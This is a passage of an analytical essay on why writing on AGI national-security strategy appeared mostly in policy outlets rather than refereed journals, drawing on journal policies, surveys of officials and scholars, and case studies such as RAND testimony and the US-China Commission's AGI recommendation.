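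Authors cannot save much time by submitting to several journals at once. International Security and Orbis permit simultaneous submissions, but Security Studies and the Texas National Security Review do not consider manuscripts under review at another journal. Foreign Affairs assumes a submission is exclusive unless the author says otherwise.

Publishing an argument in a magazine first may also make it harder to place in a refereed journal. International Security warns that earlier publication elsewhere will probably reduce a manuscript's chances, and Security Studies discourages submissions with substantial amounts of previously published text. An author who has published an argument in Foreign Affairs would therefore need to develop it considerably before submitting it to either journal, and might decide the extra work is not worthwhile.

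A year of review does less harm to an article about what would happen if AGI arrived than to a forecast. A description of what the best model can do would be out of date within months. Reasoning about when states attack ages much more slowly, because it depends on what governments fear and what force can achieve.

### What editorial selection allowed

Editors could publish conditional arguments without first deciding whether forecasts of AGI were right. Mitre could ask senators to plan for AGI without predicting it, and Sullivan and Feldman could describe eight possible worlds without assigning them probabilities. Journals also allow such reasoning, and formal models of war depend on it. But a magazine editor can decide that the possible consequences justify an essay, whereas a referee may also ask what the argument adds to existing research.

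Editors also accepted authors from outside universities, which was valuable for work on AGI because many of the people who know how AI companies operate have never held an academic post. The refereed journals do not require an academic post either, but the Texas National Security Review generally refuses submissions from private email addresses. That rule could exclude an independent researcher, though not an employee of RAND or OpenAI.

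Editors at Foreign Affairs ask about an author's positions and experience, and many of the magazine's writers on AI have been senior officials or executives. An unknown graduate student might therefore have a better chance at a journal whose referees do not see the author's name.

Authors could also be brief. Sarah Kreps made her case for faster progress toward AGI in four pages. A full journal article would have had to survey earlier research and deal with more objections. Her paper is worth reading for its unusual idea and clear reasoning.

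Analysts who worked quickly could influence decisions before they were made. RAND's strategists replied to the paper on MAIM within days, and Mitre testified while the Pentagon was preparing its next defense strategy. Even a perfect article on the same questions would have been too late for either purpose if it had appeared in 2026. Speed is less useful for a claim that will guide policy for decades, because an error may do more harm than a delay.

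### What it left undone, and what referees miss

Authors who published without peer review mainly escaped anonymous criticism. A young scholar may hesitate to tell a former secretary of state in public that an argument is wrong, but can do so safely as an anonymous referee. Anonymity is especially useful in a small field, where critics may depend on the author for invitations, jobs or research money. The two collections of AGI essays by IR scholars shared organizers, so the contributors had some reason to be polite to one another.

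Readers also lose full sourcing. Foreign Affairs expects authors to be able to supply citations, so the evidence may exist, but articles have few footnotes and readers have to look for it themselves. When Kahl estimates American firms' share of the world's AI computing power, for instance, a skeptic would want to know who counted the chips and whether the total includes chips that companies rent abroad.

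A journal would also press authors to define their terms. International Security tells its authors to define key terms precisely and avoid "fuzzy concept words", whereas the editors of the Kreps collection let each contributor decide what AGI meant. A strict definition makes a single article easier to test, but two authors could each define AGI precisely and still mean different things, so their articles would not be comparable.

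Referees catch only some errors, however. A few specialists from one or two fields read the manuscript, usually without pay, and International Security leaves the checking of facts and citations to the author. Two experts on nuclear strategy could easily miss a mistaken assumption about how AI models improve. Errors in International Security can still be challenged after publication, because the journal publishes letters of up to 1,000 words about its articles and lets the author reply in the same issue, where later readers can find both.

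Referees and academic editors may also favor familiar questions. International Organization states that it prefers general questions that scholars already debate. This helps authors who can present AGI as a new case of an old problem, as Burdette and Demelash did with preventive war. Such an article would be harder to write about an AGI that acts as an independent power, because little earlier research covers how to deter a machine or bargain with one.

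Familiarity also has advantages. Burdette and Demelash could take a list of conditions to check from decades of research on preventive war, which makes their low estimate of the danger more persuasive than a new theory without past cases would be. But if journals publish only work on the parts of the AGI problem that resemble nuclear weapons, officials may learn a great deal about attacks on data centers and very little about losing control of the AI systems inside them. The Texas National Security Review says it tries to avoid the "pathologies" of academic review, but it still relies on referees.

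### Delay, rejection and lack of submissions

Slow journals, unfavorable decisions and authors who never submit would each leave different evidence, though the public can see only part of it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where to look | Is the evidence public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Articles by authors who started in 2023 appear by 2026, and more follow from authors who started later | Tables of contents, received and accepted dates, journal versions of preprints | Mostly |
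| Rejection | Journals receive manuscripts on AGI and reject them more often than comparable papers | Editors' files and referees' reports | Only totals for all subjects |
| Lack of submissions | Few manuscripts on AGI arrive, because authors choose other outlets | Submission systems, authors' publication lists and their own accounts | Partly |

Delay is unlikely to be the only reason the partial search of ten journals found no article mainly about AGI by December 2026. A scholar who began work in January 2023 and took a year to write could have submitted an article in January 2024. Even with two rejections of four months each, eight months at a third journal and nearly six months for a revision, the article would have appeared by the end of 2025.

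Authors who were prompted by later events could still be waiting for publication. Someone who started writing after Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, and was equally unlucky with delays, would not see the article in print until about April 2027. If slow review explains the lack of articles so far, several should appear in 2027. If they don't, slow review will no longer be a good explanation.

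Rejection is the hardest explanation for outsiders to test. International Security's editorial report gives submission numbers, acceptance rates and decision times for 2013 to 2023, but most AGI strategy documents appeared after that period. AJPS breaks its submissions down by subfield. IR's share rose from 13 percent in October 2024 to 18 percent a year later, but the figures don't show whether any of the IR papers were about AGI.

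Even a long list of rejected manuscripts would not by itself show bias against AGI. The editors of the Turkish journal report that most of the papers they rejected without review were outside their field. Editors might reject an AGI paper that is mostly about computer chips for the same reason, rather than because they consider AGI too speculative. To show bias, a researcher would have to compare papers on AGI with papers of similar quality on other subjects, such as climate change or future weapons.

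The public record better supports the explanation that few papers were submitted. Fearon, Horowitz, Vaynman and Volpe know how to publish in refereed journals, yet they wrote about AGI for other outlets. Many of the best-known texts were also the wrong length for a journal. Sarah Kreps's paper is far too short and Aschenbrenner's series far too long to meet International Security's ordinary requirements without extensive rewriting. These authors were writing for editors, sponsors or the public from the start.

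But scholars may avoid journals because they expect to be rejected, which is reasonable for a policy paper given the rules of Security Studies. If so, the lack of submissions would partly result from how journals select. Scholars' motives can't be determined from their publication lists, and they may have had other reasons, including how universities reward research. Researchers could survey scholars about whether they considered a journal and why they decided against it.

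The journals could answer much of the question themselves. International Security and Security Studies both receive manuscripts and their summaries or abstracts through online systems. Their editors could search these for AGI, superintelligence and related terms and publish, without naming authors, how many papers arrived each year, how many they rejected without consulting referees and how many they sent to referees.

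## What officials read and what scholars are rewarded for

American officials rate think-tank reports and policy journals well above scholarly journals, so an author who wants to affect US policy has a good reason to choose a think tank or policy journal. Universities reward refereed articles more than either. Surveys document both preferences, although most of the surveys predate ChatGPT.

### Three surveys of US officials

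*2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) covers the reading habits of senior national security officials who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush. Avey and Desch tried to contact 915 officials, and 234 (about 25 percent) answered. They used these data in a 2014 article in International Studies Quarterly. About two thirds of the officials considered newspapers and classified reports very important to their work. Only 24 percent considered professional journals very important, and 18 percent academic books and articles. The survey's list of sources did not include think-tank reports.

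Good Authority, a political science website, notes that most of the respondents were fairly senior and came from the Defense Department, although junior officials across the government often use scholarship too. Rank matters because the gap between what scholars aim for and what officials need is widest at the top, according to the article as quoted by LSE (2014).

For the next survey, Avey and Desch joined the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at William & Mary. They wanted a broader and younger group of respondents, according to the Center for Political Studies (2018). TRIP (2018) received 625 responses between November 2017 and January 2018 from people who had worked on security, trade or development under Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. TRIP's summary gives no response rate. Avey, Desch and four coauthors based a 2022 article in International Studies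 Quarterly on the survey, according to TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys*. The table shows how important the officials considered each source for their jobs.

| Source | Very important (%) | Somewhat important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 69.5 | 22.3 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 62.9 | 29.5 |
| Think-tank reports | 42.4 | 52.8 |
| Policy journal articles | 35.5 | 54.1 |
| Scholarly journal articles | 18.9 | 45.9 |
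| Television and radio | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| Blogs | 11.3 | 43.0 |
| Academic books | 7.2 | 42.1 |
| Social media | 2.1 | 21.5 |

Officials were more than twice as likely to call think-tank reports very important as they were to call scholarly articles very important. But 65 percent gave scholarly articles at least some importance, so officials in Washington might still read a journal article on AGI. It is unclear where Foreign Affairs belongs in the table, since an official could count it as a policy journal or a magazine.

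In *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) instead asked officials to choose up to three main sources of information about international affairs. Officials chose internet news sites (48 percent) and printed newspapers (43 percent) more often than magazines (31 percent) and academic articles or books (20 percent). The list again omitted think-tank reports. Only 291 of the 3,579 officials contacted responded, about 8 percent, so these figures are less reliable than those from 2011.

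### Why officials pass over journal articles

In its 2017 survey, TRIP asked what kept respondents' colleagues in government from using academic work. The most common complaint was lack of time to follow it, which 56 percent called a very significant obstacle, while 45 percent said the same of its abstractness and 35 percent of its lateness. Few blamed statistics. Asked for an example of useless research, one official in the 2011 survey named any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages, a limit that even the shortest articles in International Security exceed.

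Journal articles on AGI are at a particular disadvantage with officials. In 2017, 64 percent of officials considered policy analysis very useful and 53 percent said so of case studies of recent events, compared with 10 percent for formal models and 7 percent for theoretical analysis. There has been no war over AGI to study, so journal articles on the subject would have to rely heavily on theory, models or analogies with older technologies. Officials would probably welcome the analogies most, since 40 percent considered historical case studies very useful.

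Officials may read the short version of an idea even when a long one exists. Avey and Desch asked officials how they had learned about Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations", the thesis that future conflicts would be mainly between cultures. Of the 202 who answered, 64 percent had read his Foreign Affairs article and 39 percent his book. But among officials who knew Kenneth Waltz's theory, which explains states' behavior by the distribution of power among them, more had read his main book (47 percent) than his articles in scholarly journals (37 percent) or in The National Interest, a policy magazine (32 percent). A scholarly work can therefore reach officials, although Waltz's book had been in print for three decades and is a standard university text.

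Officials also weren't always persuaded by the theories they knew. Ninety percent knew Huntington's thesis, but only 37 percent of those who knew it were very or somewhat confident that it was right, and 32 percent said it influenced their work. Almost all of the officials knew the theory of mutual assured destruction, and 56 percent said it influenced their work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore chose a name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that most national security officials would understand at once, which may have helped the proposal spread whatever its merits.

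Scholars might have more influence if they agreed. In an experiment within the 2017 survey, TRIP told officials that 52, 74 or 93 percent of international relations experts had concluded that some policy would benefit the United States. The share of officials who said this would make them more likely to support the policy was 27 percent when the figure was 52 percent, and 77 percent when it was 93 percent. The policy was unspecified and the officials were predicting their own reactions, so the effect on a real decision could be much smaller. Still, the result suggests one advantage a body of research on AGI could have over a single essay, which is that it would show whether specialists agree.

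### What officials think about AGI

None of the questions about reading mentioned AI, so the answers don't show whether officials who value think-tank reports have read any on AGI, or whether those who ignore journals have read Aschenbrenner's essays. All the surveys also began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the last one by four weeks. Its list of pressing foreign policy issues included cybersecurity and climate change but not AI.

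*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject. It reports a survey of national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, which included questions about when AGI-like and superintelligent systems might arrive. The survey had 111 respondents, according to Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner report that a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. Respondents also preferred not to prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

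This is good evidence that people in the field have opinions about advanced AI, but 111 respondents are a small group. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project, so it is worth checking how Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worded the questions and recruited participants. The Institute for Security and Technology says, however, that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

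*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes one respondent who complains that the government depends on "industry voices" for its knowledge of AI and another who calls the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the problem is. If it is common, documents from AI companies and their former employees have an advantage that the surveys of reading habits could not detect. Officials may turn to these authors for their technical knowledge, regardless of where they publish.

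### From a RAND paper to the Senate

Mitre's Senate testimony of March 25, 2025, which drew on his paper with Predd from about six weeks earlier, is the clearest case of a text on AGI reaching officials. The other sources he names in his notes are an article in The Atlantic about doubts over the AI boom, Senate testimony by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a book by Michael Horowitz, and he cites no journal articles.

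The book is *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which Princeton University Press published in 2010. Mitre cites it on the importance of adopting a technology well. Scholarship thus did reach the Senate, but it took 15 years and came through a think tank. The book's argument still applied because it was about how armed forces adopt new weapons in general.

The paper's ideas reached the subcommittee, since Mitre, a co-author, presented them there. It is unknown whether the paper led to his invitation. He is a vice president of RAND and directs its work on global and emerging risks, so the senators might have invited him anyway. His testimony is also not evidence that anyone acted on the ideas. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre advised the government to learn what current AI can do, try it out in national security work, and prepare plans for contingencies such as a loss of control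 or a sudden Chinese lead. Other people were giving similar advice, so the government could follow all of it without having been influenced by RAND.

A defense strategy organized around the five problems, or an official's account of how the paper changed a draft, would be stronger evidence. Even then, officials might have used the paper to justify a choice they had already made. In the 2017 survey, a third of officials considered it very important to seek out academic research as outside support for a policy, and they could use a RAND paper the same way.

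### A Manhattan Project without a source

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its first recommendation on technology. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give the necessary equipment a "DX" rating, so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

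The recommendation cites no source, although the chapter has more than 600 notes. It also defines AGI inconsistently, first as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled the best human experts would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, so Congress could not use it to tell when the project had succeeded. An editor or referee would probably have caught the inconsistency.

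The rest of the chapter's AI material covers chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses. The Commission often cites think tanks, particularly Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An analyst from the center testified at a Commission hearing in February 2024. The Commission also relies on Reuters, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and research services for Congress. In its footnotes it cites two Foreign Affairs articles from 2023, one about Chinese innovation in manufacturing and one expressing doubt about China's strength in AI. These sources resemble those that officials in the 2017 survey said they read.

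None of this evidence shows that China was racing to AGI. The Commission describes a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a program to spread AI through the economy, and it finds that the United States was ahead in most of what AI requires. It also cites a study reporting that China has trouble adopting AI widely. A journalist who went through all 793 pages of the Commission's report found AGI mentioned only where the Commission recommends racing to it. That doesn't prove that China had no AGI program, but readers cannot check the main reason for the recommendation.

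Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave reasons in an interview quoted by Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024). He said that China was racing toward AGI and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The second point is an argument for using a technology well as much as for inventing it first. Horowitz's history of military innovation would lend more support to using it well.

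Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness* five months before the Commission's report, and he too wanted the government to lead an AGI project. He may have influenced the Commission, but showing that would require a citation, a draft or a commissioner's recollection. The Commission had begun its hearings on emerging technology before his essays appeared, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project is an obvious one for anyone who thinks of AI as a strategic weapon.

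The same caution applies to later events. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, notes that the United States seemed to be moving in the Commission's direction. It cites new export controls on chips and models, an executive order by President Biden on AI infrastructure, and President Trump's support for Stargate, a private plan to invest $100 billion to $500 billion in data centers (the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money). But Washington had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022, and private investors had their own reasons to build data centers. The recommendation's effect on the debate is easier to see, because critics quoted and answered it directly.

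### What universities reward

The evidence on scholars' incentives comes mainly from a late 2019 survey of international relations scholars at American colleges and universities. Of the 5,251 scholars who received it, 971, or about 18 percent, answered at least one question. Only 31 percent agreed that their university valued policy work in tenure and promotion decisions, while 44 percent disagreed. Sixty-three percent thought universities should value it. Department chairs and deans of policy schools have also said they prize refereed publications.

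Even so, 58 percent of the scholars who responded had done policy work at least several times a year over the previous five years, and 63 percent had written opinion articles or blog posts. These figures are probably somewhat high, because scholars who like policy work were more likely to answer. About 21 percent of respondents had written for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, compared with 12 percent of all the scholars contacted.

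Scholars wrote short pieces more often than they took full-time policy jobs, as one would expect of people who need time for research but benefit from having their names in print. The commissioned essays on AGI fit this pattern, since an established scholar could apply an existing theory in a few pages and get credit for it without giving up a year of research.

Seventy-four percent of professors with endowed chairs did policy work at least several times a year, compared with 52 percent of assistant professors, who usually do not yet have tenure. A junior scholar who wanted to write about AGI would therefore have more reason than Fearon to write a journal article, but also more to lose if two journals rejected it as the tenure decision approached. Such a scholar might prefer a safer subject, though this is only a plausible guess because the survey did not ask about choices of subject.

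Thirty-six percent of respondents also worried that scholars distort their opinions to please policy audiences, but fewer than 5 percent admitted to tempering or withholding their own. If the worry is justified, a refereed literature on AGI would be a useful check on commissioned essays and reports for sponsors, though less useful if referees favored particular conclusions.

None of the surveys cited here measures scholars' interest in AGI. The latest full survey in TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* is from 2022, three years before AGI became a main subject in Foreign Affairs. TRIP also runs short polls on current debates. In *Snap Poll 24 Report*, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked American scholars about the Iran War. TRIP could use a similar poll to ask scholars whether they had written about AGI, where they had sent the work, and whether they expected it to help them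 get tenure.

### Two readings of the incentives

AGI strategy may appear outside journals because most of its authors have little use for a refereed article. A RAND analyst needs to reach officials, a former official may want to influence the next administration, and a company author may want customers, investors or favorable rules. None of them normally needs a journal article for promotion, and all of them would have to wait months for one to be published. The officials' ratings of think-tank reports and the jobs held by Foreign Affairs contributors support this explanation.

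The support is indirect, however, because none of the surveys asked institute staff, former officials or company employees what their employers reward. These careers also overlap with university ones. Thirty-eight percent of the officials who answered Avey and colleagues' survey had held a post at a university or college, and 29 percent at a think tank or foundation. Kahl and Sullivan both became professors. Someone hoping for a traditional academic job after a few years at an institute would still benefit from a refereed article.

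On the other reading, career incentives make the lack of journal articles harder to explain. University scholars gain most from refereed articles, so any who were doing serious research on AGI should have been sending it to journals, and an essay for RAND would be an extra. The 2019 survey supports the premise that refereed articles count most, but it cannot show whether few scholars worked on AGI or journals rejected their papers.

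The two readings are compatible because they describe different people. The first explains well why authors at RAND and OpenAI published where they did, but not why university scholars such as Vaynman and Volpe did, since they could have gained from another article in a leading journal. For them, the invitation to write a short essay may have mattered more than any general preference for magazines or reports.
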